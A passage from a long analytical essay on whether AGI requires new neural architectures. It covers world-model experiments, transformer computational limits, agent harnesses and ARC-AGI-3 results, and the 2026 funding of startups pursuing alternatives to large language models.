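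A probe can detect information that a network never uses, so the researchers also altered the network's internal activity to represent a different board. The predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, so the network had learned to track the position and use it. Every move in Othello is an action that changes the board, so the network had learned a model of how a very small world responds to actions through next-token prediction.

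Another team trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through New York City. The models almost always produced legal turns, but the team also tested whether all of a model's answers fitted a single map. Two routes that end at the same corner should allow the same continuations, yet the models often treated such routes differently. The map the team drew from the models' answers included streets that don't and couldn't exist. The models also did worse when the team forced them to take detours.

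The Othello experiment tested whether a network contains and uses information about its world, while the New York experiment tested whether a network's behaviour is consistent everywhere, which is much harder to achieve. A model that gets one turn in a thousand wrong will still complete a 100-turn route correctly about 90 percent of the time, but its errors across a whole city will imply many streets that don't exist.

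The training data also matters. When the New York team applied its tests to Othello, a model trained on randomly generated games did well, but one trained on championship games did badly. Good players avoid most of the positions that random play reaches, so their games omit much of how the board behaves.

LeCun's first premise is therefore false as a general claim about next-token training. A narrower version is true: a model can do very well in familiar conditions with an internal picture that fails when a road is closed. That would be a serious fault in an agent working alone, but more varied training might reduce it without a new architecture.

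Some critics still argue that LLMs have no model of the world. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes text generation as a random walk on a graph of tokens, and concludes that LLMs only track patterns in language. But in the paper's own formula, the probability of each step depends on the whole text so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, so a network can't store the probabilities in a table. It has to calculate them, and the Othello network did so by computing the state of the board. Producing one word after another, with some words more likely than others, doesn't rule out a world model, since a person dictating a letter does the same.

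Quattrociocchi and colleagues are more convincing about what text leaves out. A transcript of "say that again and see what happens" omits the tone of voice that would make it obvious to a listener whether it was a threat. No amount of computation can recover information that isn't in the input, though a model that also takes in sound or video receives more information.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

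Planning involves long chains of dependent steps, and there are proven limits on how many such steps a transformer can carry out before it outputs a token. The network has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. A longer input adds parallel computation within each layer but doesn't add layers.

Suppose a text lists a series of swaps among five cups in a row, and a model has to work out where each cup ends up. Following 1,000 swaps one at a time takes 1,000 steps. Combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, takes about ten rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the model has a fixed number of layers.

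Complexity theorists have proved that a fixed-depth transformer with realistic limits on its numerical precision can't solve this problem in one pass for lists of every length, unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same. Most of them believe the two classes are different.

Written reasoning loosens the limit. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each swap, every step is easy because the model can start from the last order it wrote. With enough written steps, a transformer can in principle do any calculation that an ordinary computer can do in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

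These theorems give little reason to think that AGI needs a different network. They apply to lists of unlimited length, so a network with many layers may handle quite long lists in one pass. V-JEPA 2's predictor is also a transformer, with 24 layers, so it has the same limit. It predicts several steps ahead by taking its own predictions as input, much as an LLM does when it reasons in text. Like the other proofs about what networks can represent, these theorems don't show whether training would find the weights.

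### Whether models only recombine what they know

A system could plan well and still be restricted to ideas that people have already had. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs Unreasonable Labs, compares an LLM to a dense net. He told Transformer that more data and parameters make the mesh finer, but small holes will always remain. He thinks people invent concepts such as number and entropy because they keep revising a mental graph of how ideas connect, whereas a trained model's weights are fixed, so it can only recombine what it has already learned.

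Cao wants to combine LLMs with symbolic AI, an older approach in which programs manipulate explicit concepts and rules. In the 1970s, researchers asked doctors how they recognized bacterial infections and turned the answers into a program with hundreds of if-then rules. People could follow the reasoning of such a program, but the program failed easily and left out whatever the doctors couldn't put into words. In a combined, or neurosymbolic, design, a neural network makes flexible guesses, and a symbolic part stores facts, applies rules or checks the results. Gary Marcus has long argued for such hybrids because he thinks neural networks alone generalize poorly to cases unlike their training data.

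The demonstration from Unreasonable Labs is not very persuasive. According to the company, an engineer asked its system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and it suggested a layered lattice covered in scales, like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's reporter and her editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and got something similar. Scientists had published papers on such lattices for decades, so neither system needed a new concept.

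It is also hard to say what "recombine" excludes. Each line of a mathematical proof follows from axioms and earlier lines by known rules, so every proof is a recombination in some sense, even celebrated ones. Cao's claim must therefore mean that there are useful ideas an LLM can't reach, and fixed weights don't obviously imply that. A model can define a new term in the text it is writing and then reason with it. It may lose the term afterwards, but that is a problem of memory. Reinforcement learning also rewards whatever works, whether or not a person has written it down, which is how AlphaZero became stronger at chess than people could have taught it to be.

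The reported proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is the hardest evidence for Cao to explain. A machine check doesn't depend on who found the proof, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original conjecture and that the proof contains no extra assumptions.

A machine check also doesn't show where the ideas came from. If the proof is correct, AI systems helped do much more than fill small gaps between known results. But people supplied the initial strategies, so Cao could still reply that the concepts guiding the work were human.

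He could also point out that a proof checker is a symbolic program, so a language model working with one is already a neurosymbolic system in the broad sense. This is fair, but it doesn't count against current techniques, because the checker is a tool attached to an ordinary trained model. A graph of concepts that rewrote itself by some method other than gradient descent would be a bigger departure from those techniques.

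A cleaner test would use a model trained only on text from before some concept existed. Claude Shannon published his definition of the entropy of a message in 1948. Researchers could train a model on earlier text, ask it how far a telegraph company could compress its messages, and see whether it arrived at a quantity equivalent to Shannon's. If it did, that would count heavily against Cao. Failure would be harder to interpret, because so much less text survives from before 1948 that the model might have learned too little.

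## Adding the missing parts around a trained model

Developers can attach more than a proof checker to a language model. Software can keep notes for a model that forgets, and restate the goal if the model drifts from it. Some people therefore think that AGI needs no better network, and that the architecture still to be found is a system built around an existing model.

Seth Herd gave an early and full statement of this view in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, when GPT-4 was new. Herd had spent about twenty years studying how the brain directs its own thinking. He compared an LLM to a person with excellent automatic language but no goals, no self-control, no memory of events and no senses. Psychologists had long built "cognitive architectures", computer models of the mind in which a central part picks the next step and separate modules handle memory, vision and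 action. Herd proposed an LLM for the central part, with these additions:

- Goal-setting: the user states a goal, and software prompts the model to split it into subgoals.
- Self-monitoring, which psychologists call executive function: further prompts ask the model whether a step worked, whether it is repeating itself and whether it should ask a person.
- Episodic memory: software saves records of earlier steps and pastes the ones that resemble the present situation back into the context.
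- Tools: the model reads descriptions of other programs, such as image recognizers, and calls them when it needs them.

He expected these parts to strengthen each other. Suppose an agent fails to order a hairbrush. Self-monitoring identifies the step that went wrong, which determines what to retrieve from memory. If the order form caused the trouble, memories of orders on similar websites will help. If the agent never found a hairbrush, it needs memories of shops that used another name for one.

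Herd thought the value of a useful agent and the low cost of experiments would attract many builders. But he declined to give dates, doubted that the additions would be enough to make existing LLMs dangerously intelligent, and acknowledged that larger models might overtake the approach.

### One round of an agent's work

The software that runs a model on a task and manages its context, memory and tools is its harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes what OpenAI's latest flagship model did in a harness that let it write and run its own programs. One of its tasks was tu93, a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols, which came without instructions. A round of play went roughly like this:

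1. Plan. The harness sends the model the current picture of the game. The model runs a route-finding program that it wrote earlier and chooses a move.
2. Act. The harness passes the move to the game.
3. Read the result. The harness returns the new picture, and another of the model's programs compares it with what the model predicted.
4. Write to memory. The model records what it has learned in a file, and the harness keeps the file.
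5. Revise. If the prediction was wrong, the model corrects its account of the rules. Astra started with a program for mazes, then added one for combat and one for the patrols.

The harness here only delivers pictures, runs code, stores files and calls the model again. The model plans, checks and revises. It also predicts the results of its actions, which LeCun says almost no agent can do.

In AutoGPT, a fixed script determined when the model should set subgoals and when it should evaluate its own work. Herd thought an LLM needed such scripts because it made each decision in a single pass through the network, so it couldn't stop to think on its own or even detect that a decision was important.

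Training has since moved much of this into the model. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the test that includes tu93, gives step-by-step reasoning as an example. Outside researchers first got GPT-3 to do this by prompting it. OpenAI then developed the idea internally and released o1, a model that reasons without a script. The foundation expects the best general ideas from harnesses to keep moving into models.

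Herd was therefore right about which abilities agents would need, but he expected more of them to stay outside the model. Goal-setting and self-monitoring now come largely from training, while tools and lasting memory remain in the harness. He also hoped agents would think in English that people could read, but OpenAI hides Astra's private reasoning, even from ARC Prize.

His commercial forecast has held up better. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex found a large market, and SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor, which makes a code editor built around LLMs, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*.

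### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

The ARC-AGI tests, which the researcher François Chollet began in 2019, offer the best evidence on how much a harness matters. A task in version 1 shows a few pairs of colored grids, each at most 30 cells by 30. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell correct. In one task, red lines act as mirrors, and the solver must draw the reflections of blue-green diamonds. Each task has its own rule, and knowing facts or words doesn't help.

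Version 2, from March 2025, has the same format, but its tasks combine several rules, so the solver has to finish one step before it can work out the next. People take about 30 seconds on a version 1 task and about five minutes on a version 2 task.

LLMs that answered immediately did badly on version 1, and making them larger hardly helped. ARC Prize says this is because pretrained models retrieve and blend patterns from their training data, which contains nothing like a rule invented for a single puzzle. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the puzzles with a program that tried combinations of handwritten operations.

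Reasoning before answering changed this. A model that reasons can guess a rule, test it on the examples and guess again if it fails. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7 percent in December 2024 with six parallel attempts at each task. With 1,024 attempts it reached 87.5 percent, at about $4,500 a task. A little over a year later, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93 percent for $1.88 a task. On version 2, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2 percent in December 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think soon reached 84.6 percent.

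Practice may account for part of the rise. While solving one task, Gemini 3 correctly named the colors that ARC's numbers stand for, although its prompt contained only the numbers and never mentioned ARC. Its training data must have included a good deal about the test. A developer could also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not.

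Version 3, released in March 2026, is harder to rehearse. It consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell, and nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The foundation made the private games deliberately different from the public ones. For each level that a model completes, the score is basically

(h/a)²

where h is the number of actions that a fairly good human player needed and a is the number the model took. Twice as many actions as the human earns 25 percent, and ten times as many earns 1 percent. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count.

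Every leading model scored below 1 percent when the test launched. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that Chollet said any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI. Scores improved in less than six months.

| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | Private | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Private | 7.8% |
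| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Private | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's memory features | Private | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public (easier) | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's memory features | Public (easier) | 38.3% |

### Where the improvement came from

The memory features in the table are simple. ARC Prize's Standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every move, keeping only what the model writes in its visible reply, and drops the oldest messages once the history exceeds 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every turn. OpenAI had trained Sol to keep its reasoning and to continue from a summary when a conversation grew too long, which is known as compaction. With both features on,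 Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled, and it produced a sixth as much text.

OpenAI has an interest in that result, but ARC Prize found the same thing in its own tests of Astra. It reran the private games in a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which retains reasoning and uses compaction. Astra's best score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent, and the cost of the run fell from about $26,000 to $19,000.

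TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, which many people compared, came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8 percent to Astra's 62.7 percent entirely because of the new model, since the system around it hadn't changed. Better memory raised Sol's score only to 38.3 percent, even on the easier games, so the memory features seem to help most when the model is already good.

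The improvement from 62.7 to 99.9 percent came entirely from a change in system architecture, because the weights were the same. The change was modest, since the second harness only restored a kind of memory that OpenAI's training relied on and the Standard harness had removed.

The earlier steps are harder to classify. Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's jump, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* lists reinforcement learning and specially labeled data as plausible causes. Either would count as progress in training methods. Anthropic and OpenAI may also have changed their networks. The test scores can't rule that out, but they could be explained without it.

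TNW gives the harness even more credit, concluding that the scaffolding outperformed the reasoning setting. With Astra's reasoning effort set to "none", the model still scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter, far above its best score in the Standard harness. But "none" may not stop Astra from reasoning. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 percent with effort at "none" and only 17.5 percent at "low", which would be very odd if "none" meant no thinking. With private reasoning off, the model can still think in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

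Whether help from a harness should count depends on what the harness contains. Researchers at Duke University built one while working with three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of another game, but the score stayed at 0 on yet another. Such a harness contains its designers' insight into certain kinds of game, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper reasonably rejects these scores as a measure of the model.

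Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a similar complaint, that Astra's top score relied on proprietary scaffolding and heavy prompt optimization. The point about scaffolding is fair, but "heavy prompt optimization" doesn't fit ARC Prize's description of the harness, which preserves context and summarizes it. OpenAI uses the same features in ChatGPT and Codex. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness. But if AGI means a system that can do most cognitive work, general-purpose memory is as legitimate a part of it as the network.

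Astra also learned from little experience. In the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. So a model with fixed weights can learn from fewer trials than people need, at least in small artificial worlds. But the best run cost about $340 for each of the 55 private games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $18 for each game they solved.

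### Conclusions from low scores

Before these results, some researchers had taken low scores on version 2 as evidence that AGI needs a different architecture. In *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning*, Ingram and Merritt (2025) trained a transformer with 1.7 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth the size of GPT-3. They fine-tuned it separately on 302 kinds of puzzle. On 210 of them, it got more than 80 percent of the cells right but fewer than 10 percent of the complete grids. On version 2, it got 0.34 percent of the complete grids right. They concluded that transformers can't combine local patterns into a whole, and that progress requires hybrid architectures with different modules for different kinds of task.

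Much of the gap between per-cell and whole-grid accuracy arises because a single wrong cell spoils the grid. A model that gets each cell right 98 percent of the time, with independent errors, will complete a 10-by-10 grid correctly only 13 percent of the time. Ingram and Merritt also point to the limit on what a fixed number of layers can compute in one pass, but a model can do more computation by writing out its reasoning. Their paper is from November 2025, one month before GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2 percent.

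Vahdati and colleagues conducted a broader survey, covering 82 approaches. Program search, neural networks and combinations of the two all scored lower on version 2 than on version 1, usually by a factor of two or three. Because the drop was so consistent, they attribute it to a limitation that is "architectural rather than merely a question of 'more compute'". But their figures include Gemini 3 Deep Think, whose score fell by only about an eighth, from 96 percent on version 1 to 84.6 percent on version 2.

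The survey answers that such scores cost $7 to $14 a task and depend on training that nobody outside the company can inspect, while the best entry under the contest's tight computing limits reached only 24 percent. This is a good argument that existing methods are inefficient, but it doesn't show that they can't go further. The survey also cites a top score of 13 percent on an early preview of version 3 as a sign that current architectures lack something essential. Astra's results came about six months after the survey.

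The survey does contain one result in favor of new networks. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters, applies the same small network repeatedly to improve its answer. It solved 45 percent of version 1 and about 8 percent of version 2. On puzzles like these, a better network can evidently make up for much smaller scale, but the model only solves puzzles and is far from a general assistant.

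### Whether the right harness is hard to find

Finding the right system to build around a trained model may itself be a hard scientific problem, and this is a better argument against system architecture as a route to AGI than low test scores are. AutoGPT had goals, memory, tools and a step for judging its own work, but it kept getting stuck in loops and accomplished little, so the obvious arrangement wasn't enough. If human thought depends on precise coordination among many parts, builders could try thousands of arrangements without finding the right one, and companies might reach AGI sooner by changing how they train models.

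The results since then suggest that the main weakness was the model. Suppose a job takes 50 steps and one bad step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes 8 percent of its jobs, while one that gets each step right 99.5 percent of the time finishes 78 percent. A clever loop can catch some errors, but a model that often misjudges its own work will miss many. Once the model is reliable, a simple loop may be enough. Astra scored 99.9 percent in a very simple harness.

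More elaborate harnesses have a mixed record. ARC Prize (2026) describes one entry in its current contest that did best with all its extra machinery switched off. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists teams' self-reported scores on the public games. A system with six fixed agent roles scored 38.1 percent for $18,000, while another entry scored 63.1 percent for less than $5,000.

Small developers may still find large improvements. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5 in the Strands open-source harness, compared with an official score of 30.16 percent. The vendor is describing its own product, so the claim needs an independent check. If it holds up, outsiders can raise a model's performance far above its official score without retraining it, much as Herd expected.

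However, all this evidence comes from tasks that make memory easy to manage. The games have fixed rules, the model can see when it has reached a new level, and most people who finish a game do so in under ten minutes. ARC Prize warns that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. An agent that did a job for a year would have to decide which of thousands of old conversations still mattered, often without learning for months whether it had chosen well. Builders could try new harnesses for that job as cheaply as they do now, but would wait much longer to find out which worked.

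## Where money and researchers are going

Testing a new network or a new way of learning costs far more than trying a new harness. According to the direction premise, somebody will pay for these tests, and events in 2026 give the premise some support. Five startups that want to replace today's language models, or get around their main limits, raised about $4.3 billion that year.

### Companies looking beyond larger language models

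The table lists those five and Safe Superintelligence, which raised most of its known money earlier.

| Company | Founders | Money raised | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | $1 billion, 2026 | World models of physical space |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | Over $1 billion, March 2026 | World models that let a system plan |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind | Over $1 billion, April 2026 | Reinforcement learning without human data |
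| Flapping Airplanes | Aidan Smith, Asher Spector and Ben Spector | $180 million, January 2026; $1 billion, October 2026 | Models that need far less data |
| Core Automation | Jerry Tworek, formerly of OpenAI | $100 million by May 2026 | Continual learning, and designs that scale better than transformers |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI | Billions of dollars by mid-2025 | Advanced AI that is safe; no method published |

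The sums for World Labs and Ineffable Intelligence come from Transformer. Several outlets covered AMI's round, which The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs* calls Europe's largest seed round ever. Rojas (2026), in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*, cites Bloomberg for Flapping Airplanes' October round, which valued the company at $6 billion, four times its January valuation.

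Core Automation's figure is less reliable because it comes from *Core Automation*, a profile by the company-research firm Sacra. In August, Axios (2026) reported a regulatory filing in which Core Automation sought up to $500 million more. The $4.3 billion total excludes this amount because such a filing shows what a company hopes to raise.

Safe Superintelligence is the hardest company to classify because it has released no research or product since it started in 2024, so outsiders can't tell whether it is working on a new architecture. Observer's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s A.I. Startup Hits $12B Valuation* (2025) gives its valuation as $32 billion. Rojas mentions $8 billion in connection with Nvidia's investments in the company but doesn't make clear whether all of it came from Nvidia.

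Some of these companies are tiny for the money they have. AMI had about 12 employees when it raised its billion dollars, or more than $80 million per employee. Flapping Airplanes has "a couple dozen people", according to one of its investors, or roughly $50 million each. Much of the money will presumably go on computing, and both companies will hire. Still, funding doesn't seem to be scarce for researchers with strong reputations.

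Odyssey, which also builds world models, raised $310 million. Investors have invested less in some other approaches, with only $13.5 million going to Yuan Cao's Unreasonable Labs, which combines language models with symbolic AI. Including both companies, the 2026 total is about $4.6 billion.

That total probably overstates the money going into new architectures, because a company can spend part of what it raises on other work. Flapping Airplanes is also developing what it calls a megakernel, a single program that lets a graphics chip train a model, answer users and run a video game at the same time. The program is meant to leave the chip idle less often, according to UA.News' *Flapping Airplanes raises $1B at $6B valuation*. Asher Spector told Bloomberg that a 10 percent performance boost for every chip would be worth a great deal. He is surely right, but such a gain would help an ordinary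 transformer as much as a new architecture.

AMI plans to move into products eventually. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, has predicted that within six months every company will call itself a world-model company to raise funding. His prediction is a good reason to be cautious about totals for world-model investment, which may include companies that have only adopted the label.

### Whether Discovery Loop belongs on the list

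The newest large funding round is the $1.2 billion seed round that Discovery Loop announced on 2 December. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded the company in August with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. Its team has 43 people, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*.

Discovery Loop wants to automate the cycle of proposing a hypothesis, running an experiment, evaluating the result and learning from it. It will start with machine learning research and be its own first customer. It reports more than 5,000 automated loops in which AI agents improved its models and infrastructure. Dean claims that each employee is at least ten times as productive as people at other organizations he knows, but Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) notes that the company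 gave no data for this claim.

None of this commits Discovery Loop to a new architecture. Its agents might find one, or they might spend years making ordinary transformers a little cheaper. The company therefore doesn't belong with those that have bet on a particular alternative to LLMs. Including its funding raises the 2026 total of money that could pay for finding an alternative to $5.8 billion.

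Other companies are less directly involved in the search for a new architecture. Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos co-founded, raised $12 billion in June, twice as much as all the companies in that total combined. But its stated goal is AI that automates the manufacture of complex physical systems, and that might or might not require a new architecture.

Accelerated Understanding, by contrast, has dropped the transformer in favour of neural operators, networks that learn how physical quantities change over space and time. It says its model handled five trillion pieces of data in a single prompt, though the model is for physics rather than language. Co-founder Anima Anandkumar won't discuss funding. AsiaOne's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026) describes an offer letter that would have given her and her co-founder 35 percent of Prometheus, with more than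 $2 billion of financing planned. They kept their own company instead. Investors evidently notice researchers with unusual designs, at least when the researchers are already well known.

Broader counts use the word "neolab", meaning a startup organized around a research idea rather than a product. Rojas cites one analysis that found more than 40 neolabs, which have together raised over $40 billion since 2024, and another that found 29 with $23 billion. The label covers very different businesses. Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded, raised $2 billion in 2025 and now reportedly earns revenue at a rate of more than $100 million a year. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* says these labs all believe that progress now depends on fundamentally new approaches. Not all of their money pays for the search for those approaches,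 so $40 billion is better treated as an upper limit on its funding.

### The comparison with data centres

According to Tom's Hardware (2026), the four largest builders of data centres, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. That is about 160 times the $4.6 billion that went to the startups with a stated alternative.

The figures measure different things, so they don't show that the industry spends $160 on scaling for every dollar it spends on new ideas.

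Capital spending buys buildings and chips, and the same chips can be used to train a larger transformer, answer customers' questions or test an untried design. The four firms also rent out computing, and a startup that raises a billion dollars may well pay a large part of it to one of them. In that case, the startup's funding and that firm's capital spending partly cover the same machines.

The $4.6 billion also leaves out the extensive architecture research that large companies do themselves. Google researchers introduced the transformer, Titans and Hope, and Meta developed V-JEPA 2. The four firms would match the startups' funding if they devoted 0.6 percent of their new equipment to testing new designs, and they could easily be devoting several times that share.

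Venture funding is a fairer comparison because both figures are for investments in startups. BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia and Jane Street back Mira Murati’s AI start-up* (2025) reports that American startups raised $162.8 billion in the first half of 2025, and that 64.1 percent of it, or about $104 billion, went to AI. The $4.6 billion from 2026 is about 4 percent of that AI total. The comparison is rough because the years differ and some of the 2026 companies aren't American, but it suggests that companies openly pursuing alternatives get a small share of the money even among startups.

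A small share can still pay for a great deal of research. If a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP costs $500 million, as in the earlier cost calculation, a billion dollars would buy two such runs, with nothing left for salaries. The largest test-time training experiment by Tandon and colleagues used a 170,000th as much compute, so at the same price per FLOP it would cost about $3,000, and a billion dollars would buy more than 300,000 experiments of that size.

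So these startups can afford to test a huge number of designs at the scale of a research paper, but perhaps only one at the scale of a leading commercial model. This makes it hard for them to pursue designs that perform poorly when small but well when large. A startup would have to choose such a design on theory alone and bet half its money on it, whereas a large company could absorb the loss.

### How large developers divide their effort

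The best public evidence on how a large AI developer uses its compute comes from Epoch AI. It estimated in 2025 that most of the compute OpenAI paid for in 2024 went to research and experiments, and that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released used only a minority of that research compute.

However, many experiments don't test new architectures. A team might train small models to choose between two mixtures of text, to find a learning rate for the next large run, or to check whether a reinforcement learning task teaches a model anything. Most of these experiments serve scaling. Suppose a developer used 80 percent of its research compute for experiments. Architecture research would get 4 percent of the research compute if 5 percent of the experiment compute went to testing new designs, and 40 percent if half of it did. Epoch's estimate is compatible with both figures.

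Demis Hassabis's description of Google DeepMind's effort as half scaling and half innovation has the same problem. "Innovation" can include better data, new training tasks and the harness, as well as new networks. He also didn't say whether he was dividing up people, money or compute, and the split could be very different for each. For example, twenty people working on a radical idea with a few hundred chips would account for a large share of a company's thinking but very little of its compute.

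His remark may also be out of date. Infobae, citing Reuters, reports that Hassabis gave up his main management role when Alphabet, Google's parent company, reorganized its AI division on 5 August 2026. His successors may prefer a different balance.

The evidence that large companies fund some alternatives is better than the evidence on how much they spend. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind announced plans in early 2025 for models that simulate the world. Later that year, Meta hired Tim Brooks, who had led that effort, to build models that generate several kinds of media. Microsoft is also in the early stages of building models that create video game environments as people play. None of these companies is ignoring world models, although some of the projects might produce only a better video generator.

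### Who has moved

Some of the people who left large companies to found these startups had held senior jobs and worked directly on the methods now in use. LeCun left Meta in late 2025, and DT Next's *Meta’s former AI chief’s startup valued at $3.5 bn* reports that many of his colleagues at AMI had worked with him at Meta. Silver had led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research since 2013. Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 after about seven years. *Polski naukowiec z OpenAI chce zbudować własne imperium. Miliard dolarów na start* (2026), an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, credits him with leading the work on o1 and o3, OpenAI's early reasoning models.

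In August, Jeff Dean and his three co-founders followed, leaving Google. According to their announcement, they had worked together for 14 to 30 years. Thousands of people applied to join them within 24 hours, whether for this kind of work or for the chance to work with Dean.

Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, moved from Google to OpenAI in June 2026. Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, named him the company's lead for architecture research.

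龙, in *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父*, relays a report in The Information that Shazeer has two tasks at OpenAI, exploring new architectures and developing the existing one further. Some accounts present this as OpenAI looking beyond the transformer, but that describes only the first task, and he might spend nearly all his time on the second. Still, the job of one of the field's most successful designers now explicitly includes looking for a successor to his own design.

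Shazeer's career also gives an idea of what large companies will pay for such people. He left Google in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI. Google brought him back in 2024 through a deal that 龙 puts at $2.7 billion, more than any startup in the table raised in 2026. The price also covered other staff and a license to Character.AI's technology. Google wanted him to work on Gemini, its main line of language models, and he stayed for about two years.

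Famous departures are a poor measure of where researchers in general are going, because newspapers cover a celebrated scientist who leaves Google but not the thousands who stay. The known headcounts at AMI, Flapping Airplanes and Discovery Loop add up to roughly 80 people. A group that small could still matter, since Google's transformer paper had only eight authors. But if most architecture research still happens inside large companies, these moves show very little of it.

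The two groups aren't clearly separate either. Meta didn't invest in AMI but is expected to become a partner, according to The Decoder. Alphabet took part in the seed round of Discovery Loop, whose founders had left Google only months earlier, and its venture arm, GV, backs Flapping Airplanes. *Better Wings*, GV's essay explaining that investment, attacks the "scale orthodoxy" of the major AI labs and predicts that the next leap won't come from a bigger cluster. Yet Alphabet is building some of the biggest clusters in the world. It can profit whichever side is right, so its investments are weak evidence of what it believes.

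### Spending as a forecast

Sarma and colleagues treat investment as an indirect forecast, which they call the "market weight signal". They reason that a company that stands to lose billions has a strong reason to think carefully about where AI is going, so its spending may be more informative than its public statements. They cite more than $300 billion of planned spending on AI infrastructure by four large firms in 2025. Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received about $500 million over a decade, so the four firms planned to spend about 600 times as much in one year.

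The scale of the current boom makes it hard to dismiss as a repeat of that one. But Sarma and colleagues give three reasons for caution, each of which weakens the signal considerably.

First, the companies that spend the most also tend to make the boldest predictions, which help to justify the spending. An outsider who counts a chief executive's forecast and the company's data centres as two pieces of evidence may be counting one opinion twice. Investment in startups is circular in a similar way. Nvidia has invested in AMI, Flapping Airplanes and Core Automation, all of which need the kind of chips it sells.

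Competition can also make a company spend heavily on something it thinks unlikely. Suppose a firm sees only a 10 percent chance of AI transforming its market soon, but expects to lose $2 trillion in value if that happens and it has no data centres. Its expected loss is $200 billion, so it would rationally spend $180 billion on data centres to avoid that loss. Spending that much would not mean the firm was confident that the transformation was coming.

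Finally, they caution that some of the spending may reflect how much cash a few very rich companies have. These companies hold much of the capital and have few other investments that look as attractive.

Spending on data centres also doesn't show which architecture, if any, a company expects to lead to AGI. The company might be building them because it expects larger transformers to be enough, because it wants to run thousands of experiments on new designs, or because customers are already paying for today's models.

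Startup valuations suggest that investors think any one company will probably fail to find the right architecture. Suppose that architecture would make its owner worth $2 trillion. Flapping Airplanes' valuation of $6 billion is 0.3 percent of that. Investors who want ten times their money back, to compensate for the risk and the wait, would need to believe the company had about a 3 percent chance of success. If they also expect to profit from smaller successes, such as a program that keeps chips busy, the chance they assign to AGI could be much lower.

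A group of companies can have good odds of building AGI even if each company's odds are low. If 40 companies each had an independent 1 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 33 percent. But their chances aren't independent, because every company working with current techniques would fail if no arrangement of those techniques could be AGI. Spreading money over 40 designs doesn't protect investors against that possibility.

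## Whether incentives favour new architectures or more scaling

An investor can badly want AGI and still not fund the search for a new architecture. Building larger models may seem safer, or the investor may prefer to wait and copy whoever succeeds. The direction premise holds only if at least some investors think searching is better than these alternatives.

### Why the prize might pull money into search

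Roughly half of the world's income, more than $50 trillion a year, goes to labour. A company whose AI did a tenth of that work at a fifth of the price would take in about $1 trillion a year.

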